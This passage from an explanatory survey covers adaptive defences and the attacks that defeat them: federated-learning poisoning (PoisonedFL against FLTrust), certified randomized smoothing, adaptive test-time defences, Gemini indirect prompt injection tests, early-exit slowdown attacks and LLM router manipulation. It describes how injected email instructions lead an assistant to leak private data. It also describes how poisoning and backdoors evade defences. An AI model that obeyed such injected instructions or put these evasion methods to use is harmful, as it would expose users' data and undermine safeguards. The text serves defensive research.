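Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, including handwritten digits, photographs, medical images and readings from phone sensors, with 20% of the clients malicious. When attackers tried to ruin the model's accuracy, its error rate was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging with no attack. On one set of photographs, plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack and 90% under the worst attack, while FLTrust's worst was 20%. Attempts to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misread any input that carries a hidden mark, succeeded at most 3% of the time.

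The paper also tests an attack adapted to FLTrust, in which the attacker knew the reference update and every honest client's update, and searched each round for the malicious updates that would push the average furthest off course. With 40% of clients malicious, FLTrust still matched the accuracy that plain averaging achieved without an attack, on all six datasets.

However, with 20% malicious clients, the adapted attack produced the same error rates, to the nearest percentage point, as an older attack that ignored FLTrust. The search for the adapted attack started from that older one and evidently improved it little, perhaps because little improvement was possible or because the search was weak. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

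FLTrust also depends on how well the clean dataset represents the task. In a test on images of clothing in ten categories, raising one category's share of the clean dataset from 10% to 60% increased the error rate without an attack only from 11% to 15%. Under the adapted attack, the error rate rose from 14% to 90%, which is no better than guessing. An owner who tested the system only with honest clients would not have discovered this vulnerability.

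The owner can't simply ignore the clients either. On one version of the digits task, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

### Small pushes in the same direction

Two of FLTrust's designers, Fang and Gong, later helped develop an attack on it. Xie, Fang and Gong noticed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) that earlier attacks chose a new direction in each round, so their effects partly cancelled out. The attack they developed, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction at the start and keeps to it.

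In the illustration above, 100 sideways pushes of 0.106 reference lengths each would add up to 10.6 if they all went in the same direction, but typically to about 1.1 if their directions were unrelated. The real total would be smaller, because honest clients pull the model back as it drifts.

PoisonedFL also adjusts the strength of its attack. The server sends every client the current model, so the fake clients can check whether it has moved in the direction they are pushing it over the past 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the attacker assumes that a defence is filtering out their updates and makes them smaller. The attacker can therefore probe the defence using only the models it already receives, without knowing which defence the server uses or what data the honest clients have.

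Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and tested plain averaging and eight defences, including FLTrust. Across five datasets, the attack raised error rates by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, the model became roughly as bad as random guessing, or worse. Even the smallest increase was about four times the largest gap that Cao and colleagues had reported for FLTrust.

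These results also make a theorem in the FLTrust paper less reassuring. The theorem limits how far any number of malicious clients can move the model from its best state, but it assumes, among other things, that the server's data and every client's data come from the same source. Xie and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such guarantees often fail, and that a limited change to a model's parameters can still cause many errors.

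FLTrust has performed better in later tests. *XFED* (2026), which introduces an attack whose malicious clients do not coordinate, compared several attacks in eight combinations of data and model. PoisonedFL reduced FLTrust's accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points, and no attack reduced it by more than about 12. One of these tests had 40 clients and 250 rounds of training, whereas Xie and colleagues ran more than 2,000 rounds on handwritten digits. An attack whose effect accumulates over rounds has less time to work in a short run, which may explain part of the disagreement.

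*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust with ten clients, some of which trained on deliberately mislabelled data. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so the server never excluded a client, but the malicious clients had less weight than under plain averaging. The attack's success rate stayed near zero unless all ten clients were malicious. With half of them malicious, it rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

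*FoggyTrust* (2026) modifies FLTrust to score clients in groups of ten instead of all 100 together. The grouping helped against clients that manipulated their updates directly, but not against mislabelled data on two image datasets, because training on wrong labels still produces plausible updates. Smaller groups also mean that fewer attackers are needed to make up half of a group. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server groups them at random, there is about a one in four chance that attackers make up at least half of some group.

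### Giving the server a memory

PoisonedFL exploits the fact that FLTrust judges each round separately. Newer defences keep a record of each client. *KeTS* (2025) calculates trust partly from a client's past contributions, and *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) trains a program to raise, lower or hold each client's trust from one round to the next. A record makes a small, persistent push easier to notice, but it also brings back the marketplace problem, because a client can behave well for many rounds and then use the trust it has earned to attack.

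Attackers can also adapt to what the record measures. One defence that Xie and colleagues tested looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, but PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent. The researchers then built a detector for clients that push in exactly the same direction every round, and defeated it by reversing a small random part of the direction each time, which hardly weakened the attack.

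A trust record is also only useful if clients cannot replace their identities. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) combines trust over time with a check on each update, but it assumes authenticated clients and does not address Sybil attacks. That assumption is reasonable for a group of hospitals that know one another. On a network of phones that anyone can join, an attacker can replace each distrusted client with a new one, so the damage depends on how much weight the server gives to new clients.

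## Certified image classifiers that set the noise level for each input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known one, a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon after researchers added faint noise.

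Many defences against such alterations seemed to work until someone designed a better attack. Some researchers therefore build classifiers with a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change the classifier's answer for a given image. The leading method for large networks adds random noise to the image, and the amount of noise affects how large an alteration the certificate covers. Designers first used the same amount for every image, but later had software set it for each one. The noise level then became a signal that helps determine how much protection an image gets, and someone who alters the image may also change that signal.

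### Randomized smoothing

The method, called *randomized smoothing*, makes many copies of the image and adds independent random noise to every colour value in each copy. It then runs an ordinary classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the *noise level*, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The noise masks the attacker's alteration because it is much larger.

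Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. They measure the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. No alteration smaller than the certified radius *R* can change the majority answer:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the worst case, the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

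With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the radius is 0.5 × 3.09, or about 1.5. For comparison, an alteration of size 1 could change 100 colour values by 25 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 steps.

In the proof, the worst ordinary classifier that is still right on 99.9% of the noisy copies of the original image has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, at right angles to the direction of the alteration. The wrong answers therefore fill a *half-space*, everything on one side of the boundary. With this classifier, an alteration of size *d* reduces the share of correct votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, an alteration of size 1 leaves 86% of the votes correct, and one of size 1.545 leaves exactly half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone.

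A program can only estimate p_A by sampling. In the experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to pick the answer and 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. This took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test classifiers. Answering without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

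If the vote is too close, the program abstains. An attacker can cause this by altering the input, just inside the certified radius, so that the votes split almost evenly. The user then gets no answer instead of a wrong one, so the certificate holds, but the attacker has disrupted the service.

### Why one noise level does not suit every image

Under the formula, stronger noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. One with σ = 1.0 classified only 44% correctly, but 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3, which is impossible at the lower noise level.

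Weak noise limits the radius because the number of copies is finite. If the program uses 10,000 copies and accepts a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote proves only that p_A is at least 99.93%. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.2 times the noise level. At σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.8, no matter how clear the picture is.

Strong noise also lowers accuracy more for some categories than for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite tests by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on pictures of cats fell from 67% to 22% as the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 1.

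A classifier may easily recognise a typical picture of a ship through strong noise but need weak noise for one that resembles an aeroplane. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore used a program to find the noise level that gave the largest radius for each image. They measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, which is the share of images that a classifier gets right with at least that radius. When they also trained the classifiers this way, they reported improvements of 9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and 6% on ImageNet.

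### An alteration can change the noise too

The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses the same noise level for the original image and the altered one. Suppose the program sets σ = 0.5 for a photograph and calculates a radius of 1.5. An attacker then alters the photograph by 0.3, and the program sets σ = 0.4 for the altered version. The certificate applies to a vote on the altered photograph at σ = 0.5, but the program runs the vote at σ = 0.4. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the standard certificate does not apply to their classifier.

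Súkeník and colleagues worked out what a valid certificate would require. The worst classifier is wrong on the noisy copies that are most likely to have come from the altered image rather than the original, because these errors lose it the fewest correct votes on the original. If both images get the same noise, those copies fill a half-space, as before. If the altered image gets less noise, its copies lie closer to it, and the region of wrong answers is a ball. If it gets more noise, the region is everything outside a ball.

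This matters because, in an image with thousands of colour values, the total amount of noise hardly varies from copy to copy. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves each copy about 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7 from the image, and almost never less than 26.3. Noise with σ = 0.45 moves it about 24.9, and almost never more than 26.3. An ordinary classifier that was right on every copy further than 26.3 from the photograph and wrong on every closer one would get nearly every vote right at the higher noise level and nearly every vote wrong at the lower one. To change the result, an attacker would only need an alteration that lowered the noise level, even if it barely changed the picture.

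A real network is unlikely to behave like this, but the votes on the original image cannot rule it out, and the certificate has to hold for every classifier that would produce those votes. The result therefore shows that the certificates are invalid, but it does not show that attackers can fool the classifiers.

### How fast the noise may change

Súkeník and colleagues turned this into a limit on how much the noise level may differ between two images. Let σ₀ be the noise level for the original, σ₁ a lower one for the altered image, and *N* the number of colour values. The altered image cannot have a certificate, however small the alteration, if

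ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N

They also give a simpler condition that rules out slightly less:

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/N))

For CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, −ln(0.001) is 6.908. Dividing by 3,072 gives 0.00225, and the square root of that is 0.0474. Doubling it and subtracting from 1 leaves 0.905, whose square root is 0.951. The fuller condition gives 0.953, so the two nearly agree. (Both rely on approximations. Calculating the distribution of noise lengths directly gives a slightly stricter limit of about 0.961.)

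The table shows the lowest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the fuller condition allows. MNIST is a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

| Images | Colour values per image | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With a constant noise level of 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the certified radius is about 1.5 on any of these datasets. If the noise level varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires nearly the same noise for every image within that distance. The level may not fall below 0.477 on CIFAR-10, a drop of about 5%, or below 0.497 on ImageNet, a drop of about 0.6%. The real limits are tighter because altering the image also reduces the number of correct votes. A similar limit applies to increases in the noise level.

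Larger images are further apart, which gives the noise level more room to change between them, but they also need stronger noise, which tightens the limit. Súkeník and colleagues find that, with both effects combined, the permitted relative difference in noise level between two randomly chosen images shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

### Noise that changes slowly

One repair is to let the noise level vary, but slowly enough for a valid certificate. Súkeník and colleagues require that its logarithm change by no more than *r* per unit of distance between inputs, with *r* set to 0.01 or 0.02. At 0.01, an attacker who alters the input by a distance of 1 can lower the noise level by at most 1%, for example from 0.5 to 0.495. The attacker can still influence the noise level, but changing it much takes a large alteration, and the limit for an alteration of any given size is known in advance.

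To certify an image, the program tests increasing distances from it. At each distance, it calculates the lowest and highest noise levels that an altered image could have and checks whether the correct answer would keep its majority under both. It doesn't need to check the levels in between, because Súkeník and colleagues prove that the extremes are the worst cases. The certified radius is the largest distance that passes.

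The noise level depends on how far an image is from the 20 most similar training images, since isolated images are probably further from a decision boundary. The reported settings imply that this distance averages about 10 on CIFAR-10. With *r* at 0.01, an image at twice the average distance gets only about 11% more noise than one at the average. Even the noise levels for an all-black and an all-white image could differ by a factor of at most 1.7, whereas the levels in common use range from 0.25 to 1.0, a factor of 4.

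The gains were correspondingly small. Varying the noise certified more CIFAR-10 images at large radii than constant noise did when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but it generally did worse at 0.5. At a base level of 0.12, accuracy on unaltered images was 85.2% with varying noise and 85.1% with constant noise, and the difference was not statistically significant at any base level. Accuracy was as uneven across categories as it was with constant noise. The calculations were too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

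Súkeník and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data designed to suit it. In two dimensions, variable noise raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 400 dimensions, they had to reduce *r* from 0.2 to 0.005, and accuracy was 62.3% with either variable or constant noise. They conclude that input-dependent noise seems to have limited potential to improve on constant noise.

### Remembering earlier images

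Alfarra and colleagues had proposed a different repair, in which the program stores every image it has classified, along with the answer and certified region. If a new image falls inside an old region, it gets the old answer. If only its region overlaps one with a different answer, the program shrinks the new region so that no two certified regions with different answers overlap.

Alfarra and colleagues found no overlapping certified regions with different answers in their experiments. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare under attack, because they used ordinary test images. If such images are typically about 10 apart and most certified radii are below 2, their regions would rarely overlap. An attacker would submit images much closer together.

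The memory also creates a new way to attack the classifier. Someone who expects a particular photograph could submit an altered version first. If the classifier gets it wrong, the program stores the wrong answer and applies it to the genuine photograph later, provided that the photograph lies inside the stored region. Spammers can corrupt a filter's training data in a similar way. The memory also makes it hard to process images in parallel, because the answer for each image depends on what the program has processed before.

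### Certifying the choice of noise

The memory is unnecessary if the noise level is constant throughout the region that the certificate covers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the original certificate is then valid, however the noise level varies outside that region. This is consistent with the limit that Súkeník and colleagues found, which applies only when the noise level differs between the images being compared. They had noted that when two images have equal noise, the worst case is again a half-space.

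The difficulty is to prove that the noise level stays the same. A second network, the estimator, chooses it from a short list, and an attacker could try to fool that network just like any other. Sun and colleagues therefore apply randomized smoothing to the estimator as well. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the image with a noise level of 1.0, the same for every image. The estimator picks 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each copy, and the most common choice wins.
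2. The program uses the formula of Cohen and colleagues to calculate a radius within which no alteration can change that choice.
3. It classifies the image with the chosen noise level and calculates a radius for the answer.
4. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

The estimator needs no further estimator to protect it, because its own noise level never depends on the image.

Suppose the estimator chooses a noise level of 0.5 on 97% of the copies. Its choice is then safe against alterations up to 1.0 × 1.88 = 1.88. If the classifier gives the same answer on 99.9% of its copies, its radius is 1.545, which is also the radius of the whole system. But if the estimator chooses 0.5 on only 80% of the copies, its radius and the whole system's both fall to 0.84. An attacker who can make larger alterations than that might be able to change the noise level, so the classifier's own radius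 no longer guarantees the answer.

Both radii are estimated from random samples, so either could be wrong. Sun and colleagues allow each a 0.05% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.1%, even if the errors are related. This stricter requirement reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example. They also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

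Making the estimator hard to influence makes it less accurate. To train it, Sun and colleagues measured which noise level gave each training image the largest radius. They then added a penalty for choosing different noise levels for different noisy copies of an image. With the penalty, the estimator chose the best noise level less often, but its own radius less often limited the overall certified radius. Overall, certified accuracy was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones.

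### What the certified estimator gains

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) had already introduced another valid way to use several noise levels. The method starts with the strongest noise and accepts any answer that gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next level down, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

To certify an answer from a lower level, the program also has to show that an attacker could not produce a different majority at a higher one. Suppose a wrong answer gets 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0. An alteration of size 0.25 might raise that share to half, so the certified radius is at most 0.25, even if the vote at the next lower level is unanimous.

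Sun and colleagues compared the approaches on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, where radius 0 means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.25 | 87 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, 0.5 | 73 | 49 | 20 | 0 |
| Constant, 1.0 | 48 | 32 | 14 | 5 |
| Strongest level with a majority (Jeong and Shin) | 77 | 39 | 16 | 5 |
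| Certified estimator (Sun and colleagues) | 71 | 45 | 18 | 7 |

The estimator did better than a constant level of 1.0 at every radius, and better than Jeong and Shin's method at every radius except 0. But a constant level of 0.5 did better still at the three smaller radii, even though only the two adaptive systems had extra training for varying noise. The estimator is therefore useful mainly to a defender who needs one system for both small and large alterations. A defender concerned only with alterations up to about 1.25 would be better off with constant noise of 0.5, which is simpler and takes less computation.

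The trade-off is better when the estimator has fewer noise levels to choose from. With only 0.25 and 0.5 available, and without the extra training, the system classified 78% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 48% at radius 0.5. Compared with constant noise of 0.5, it was five percentage points more accurate on unaltered images and one point less accurate at radius 0.5. However, it could not certify any images at radius 1.75 or above.

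The results on ImageNet were similar. Choosing between noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the certified estimator reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for Jeong and Shin's method. Constant noise of 0.5 reached 64.4% and 52.4%. At radius 2, the estimator reached 17.0%, well below the 24.0% for constant noise of 1.0 and the 25.2% for Jeong and Shin's method.

Certifying the noise level as well as the answer took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 60% more than the 14.1 seconds for constant noise. Jeong and Shin's method averaged 20.2 seconds, but it takes about 42 seconds if an image needs all three levels. An attacker could raise the defender's computing costs by submitting images that are hard to recognise through strong noise. This wouldn't work against the certified estimator, which takes the same time for every image.

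Training the CIFAR-10 system took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, just finding the best noise level for each training image took 42 hours on 128 processors.

### Different noise for each pixel

A program can also vary the noise within an image, for example by adding less to the centre, where the subject usually is. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificates to this asymmetric noise and reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at large radii. The certified radius depends on the pixel with the least noise, since an attacker can concentrate the alteration there.

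Two of the three designs use the same noise pattern for every image, either fixed by hand or learned from the whole dataset. An attacker cannot change this pattern by altering an image, so the certificates for these designs are sound. In the third design, a network generates a new pattern for each image.

Hong and colleagues discuss the danger that an altered image will get different noise, and offer a proof that their third design avoids it. In the proof, they calculate the noise from the clean image and assume that every altered version gets the same noise. The guarantee follows from that assumption. But a classifier in use receives only the submitted image, and the paper's prediction procedure generates the noise for that image. If an attacker has already altered it, the noise may differ from what the proof requires. The defender could satisfy the assumption only by also having the clean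 image, and would then have no need to classify the altered one.

Sun and colleagues' method would not easily repair this design. Their estimator chooses from two or three noise levels, so neighbouring images can get exactly the same one. The network in this design produces a separate number for each of thousands of colour values, so it will rarely give two different images identical noise. The network could instead choose from a short list of noise patterns, and the defender could certify that choice, but the noise would then be much less tailored to each image.

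### The size of the alteration

Certifying the signal works here because the proof assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Attackers faced no such limit in airport screening, where a group could replace one member with another, or in logins, where a thief could copy the victim's browser completely.

The limit is often unrealistic for images too. A black sticker that covers 16 white pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, less than 2% of its area, changes 48 colour values from 1 to 0. This alteration has a size of √48, or about 6.9, which is more than three times the largest radius in the comparison above. A person could still recognise the picture, but the certificate would not guarantee the classifier's answer. The defender has to test the classifier against alterations of that size with actual attacks. Defences that adapt to each input without a certificate need such tests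 for alterations of any size.

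## Defences that adjust themselves to each input as it arrives

Certificates cover only small alterations, so many researchers have tried defences that respond to each image but offer no guarantee. An ordinary classifier is *static*, meaning it processes every image the same way after training. An *adaptive test-time defence* does extra work on each image before classifying it, usually a small optimisation. Some of these defences clean the image by changing its pixels until it scores better on some measure of normality, then pass it to a static classifier. Others adjust the classifier's parameters or internal activations.

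Adjusting the defence to each input seems promising because attackers design their alterations to fool one particular classifier. If the defence can undo the alteration or change the classifier, the attack should fail. The defence also seems to have the advantage of acting last, since it adjusts after the attacker has submitted the image.

A cleaning defence uses a fixed rule to calculate a correction *d*(*x*) from the submitted image *x*, then classifies *x* + *d*(*x*). An attacker with a copy of the defence can calculate the correction in advance and look for an image that still fools the classifier after cleaning. The signal here is the measure of how normal the image is, which the defence calculates from the image the attacker supplies.

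Suppose a classifier places images on a scale and answers "cat" above 0 and "dog" below it. The defence moves every image 2 units in whichever direction makes the classifier more confident. An attacker who can move an image by 4 units shifts a picture of a cat from 3 to −1. The defence then moves it to −3, so the classifier is still wrong and now more confident.

### Nine defences retested

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine recent defences. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers, and could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. The table gives *robust accuracy*, the share of CIFAR-10 images that the system still classified correctly under attack. The last column compares the time per image with that of the static model alone.

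| What the defence does | Claimed | Measured | Static model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Alters the image to weaken wrong answers | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the image look unaltered to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
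| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Makes answers agree across transformed copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Repairs the image with a jointly trained network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

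(The row on internal activations uses alterations of at most 2 steps. Croce and colleagues had to train that model themselves, and got 34.5% instead of 50% when they repeated the original test.)

The first five defences used static models that already resisted attacks fairly well. One left robust accuracy unchanged and the other four lowered it, three of them by only one or two points. The evidence that these defences did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

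The last four defences started from static models with almost no resistance. Removing noise with a generative model brought a real gain, from 0 to 33.7%, but one static model in the table reached 63% without any adaptive defence. Even the measured figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Several of the original tests evaluated the defended model on images altered to fool the static one. Some of these tests used AutoAttack, a popular testing program that by default returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. Many of the supposedly altered images were therefore unaltered, which made the tests even easier to pass. The defence with the stable layer scored 60.9% when tested this way. Croce and colleagues instead submitted the strongest alterations they had found, including those that had failed against the static model,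 and the score fell to 52.2%.

The designers of the defence that corrects internal activations had argued that an adapted attack was infeasible, partly because calculating how the correction would respond to a change in the image was too hard. Croce and colleagues built an attack using a rough approximation that ignored most of that calculation. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger search reduced it to 5.6%.

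The defence that raises confidence pushes the image further towards the answer the classifier has already given, so it almost never changes the answer. It had seemed effective because many attacks rely on drops in the classifier's confidence, and the defence kept confidence high. An attack that used only the classifier's answers brought the defended and undefended models to the same 66.6%.

Croce and colleagues recommend testing the complete defence both with attacks designed for it and with attacks carried over from the static model. Someone who knows the defence can always use an attack that ignores it, so an adapted attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, the search for an adapted attack was probably poor. Two of the nine papers had reported adapted attacks that were no stronger than the ordinary ones, which should have been a warning.

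An attacker may also adjust to the system's responses during the attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls such attacks self-adaptive and trains them by trial and error. It finds that a robust model also needs defences that watch for suspicious series of queries, but that self-adaptive attackers get past these defences. A test with a fixed attack can therefore overstate the protection, even if the attack was designed for that defence.

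### What became of later defences

Adding noise and then removing it became more popular as a defence after 2022, when researchers began to use diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. DiffPure, the best known of these defences, kept a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under the adapted attack published with it. A stronger attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), reduced that to 46.88%.

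*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed a more reliable way to test such defences, but *ADBM* (2024) still found the adapted tests of DiffPure insufficient. A proper test takes a lot of compute because the tester has to run a slow defence many times for each image. A slow defence may therefore look strong partly because few people have enough compute to attack it thoroughly.

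*TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion defences had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack using smooth changes that are hard for a diffusion model to remove. DiffBreak isn't bound by the usual limit on changes to each colour value, so this result isn't comparable with DiffPure's 46.88%. TARO's own defence did much better, but DiffBreak is older than TARO, and surviving an attack designed for TARO would be stronger evidence.

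Many recent defences protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares how far the model's internal description of an image shifts under weak and strong noise, and uses the result to set how strongly to correct that image. It reports substantial gains on 12 datasets and against several types of attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses a similar measurement to decide whether to correct an image at all, but its tests assume that the attacker knows the public CLIP model and is unaware of the defence. Some attackers fit that description, but several of the claims that Croce and colleagues overturned relied on the same assumption.

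Such defences have usually helped less when researchers tested them against attackers who knew about them. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduced SAFER, a defence for models that keep adjusting to new data. It reports that SAFER kept only a small advantage over an unprotected model when the attacker knew about the defence, far less than against attacks carried over from another model. *ATAC* (2025), another defence for CLIP, corrects an image only if a score passes a threshold. Its designers devised several attacks on it, including one that deliberately raises the score to trigger the correction, which then helps produce the wrong answer. They report that some robustness remained.

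A defender can also fix the whole defence in advance, so that the correction is the same for every image and an attacker cannot steer it. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) do this in *Robust Feature Inference*. They use the training data to find which of a network's internal features are hardest to disturb, and remove the influence of the others from its final layer. This adds no time per image, and they report consistent gains over the static model, including under adapted attacks.

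### Testing language models with adapted attacks

The same problem affects defences for language models. An assistant that reads a user's email may come across a message with hidden instructions, for example to forward private data to a stranger. This is an *indirect prompt injection*. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against such attacks. The tests did not include the other safeguards in Google's products.

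Three automated attack methods were tested against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks designed with the defence in place did at least as well as those designed without it. In the other eight they did worse, probably because the defended model gave the automated search for attacks confusing feedback, so testers need to try attacks designed both ways.

One of the eight defences was a filter that flags text a language model finds improbable. Even when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without any adaptation, because its instructions were in ordinary language.

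Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to recognise and ignore injected instructions. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% for the old model and 18% for the new one. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 did much better:

| Task and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
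| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and for the calendar task that method still worked almost every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing with only the old attacks would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

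They recommend several layers of defence. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information reduced the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had given 10.8% with Gemini 2.0, so the warning accounted for most of the improvement. But it could also stop the assistant from sharing information the user wants shared.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern more widely. Its adapted attacks defeated 12 published defences for language models, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

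### Networks that stop early

Some systems adjust to each input only to save computation. An *early-exit network* can give an answer at several points. It stops at the first point where its confidence is high enough and skips the remaining layers. Confidence is the signal, and an attacker who lowers it can make the network run every layer for every image.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, developed DeepSloth, an attack that keeps a network from stopping early. They measured how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0, when it never stops early, to nearly 1, when it almost always stops very early. On CIFAR-10, one network scored 0.77 with normal images and 0.01 under attack. Attacks designed only to cause errors did much less to slow the networks and often made them stop sooner, because the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

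DeepSloth also reduced that network's accuracy from 88% to 13%, which its owner would probably notice. But a version designed to preserve the network's answers kept accuracy at 81% with a score of 0.02. Users would have noticed little wrong, while the owner paid for nearly the full computation on every image.

The delay matters most when a small device runs the first part of the network and sends only difficult images to a distant server. In one test, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. The attacker needed about 2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor to alter each image, less time than the attack added to the victim's delay. A single alteration that works on any image would take the attacker even less time, but it reduced the first network's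 score only from 0.77 to 0.62.

Training the network on altered images gave partial protection. It raised the score under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but lowered the score on normal images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61. The defender therefore gives up some of the savings on normal images to keep some during an attack.

### Routers that choose between a cheap and a strong model

Companies that build on language models can make a similar saving with a *router*, a small classifier that estimates how difficult each question is and sends easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a strong model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found short strings of nonsense text that make almost any question look difficult to the router when added to it. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work well.

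Four open-source routers, set to send about half of all questions to the strong model, sent it between 88% and 100% when the text was added. The strong model usually ignored the nonsense and answered the question, so the attack could also improve the answers. With GPT-4 as the strong model, scores on school mathematics problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Customers who pay a flat price per question therefore have a reason to manipulate the router even if they wish the company no harm.

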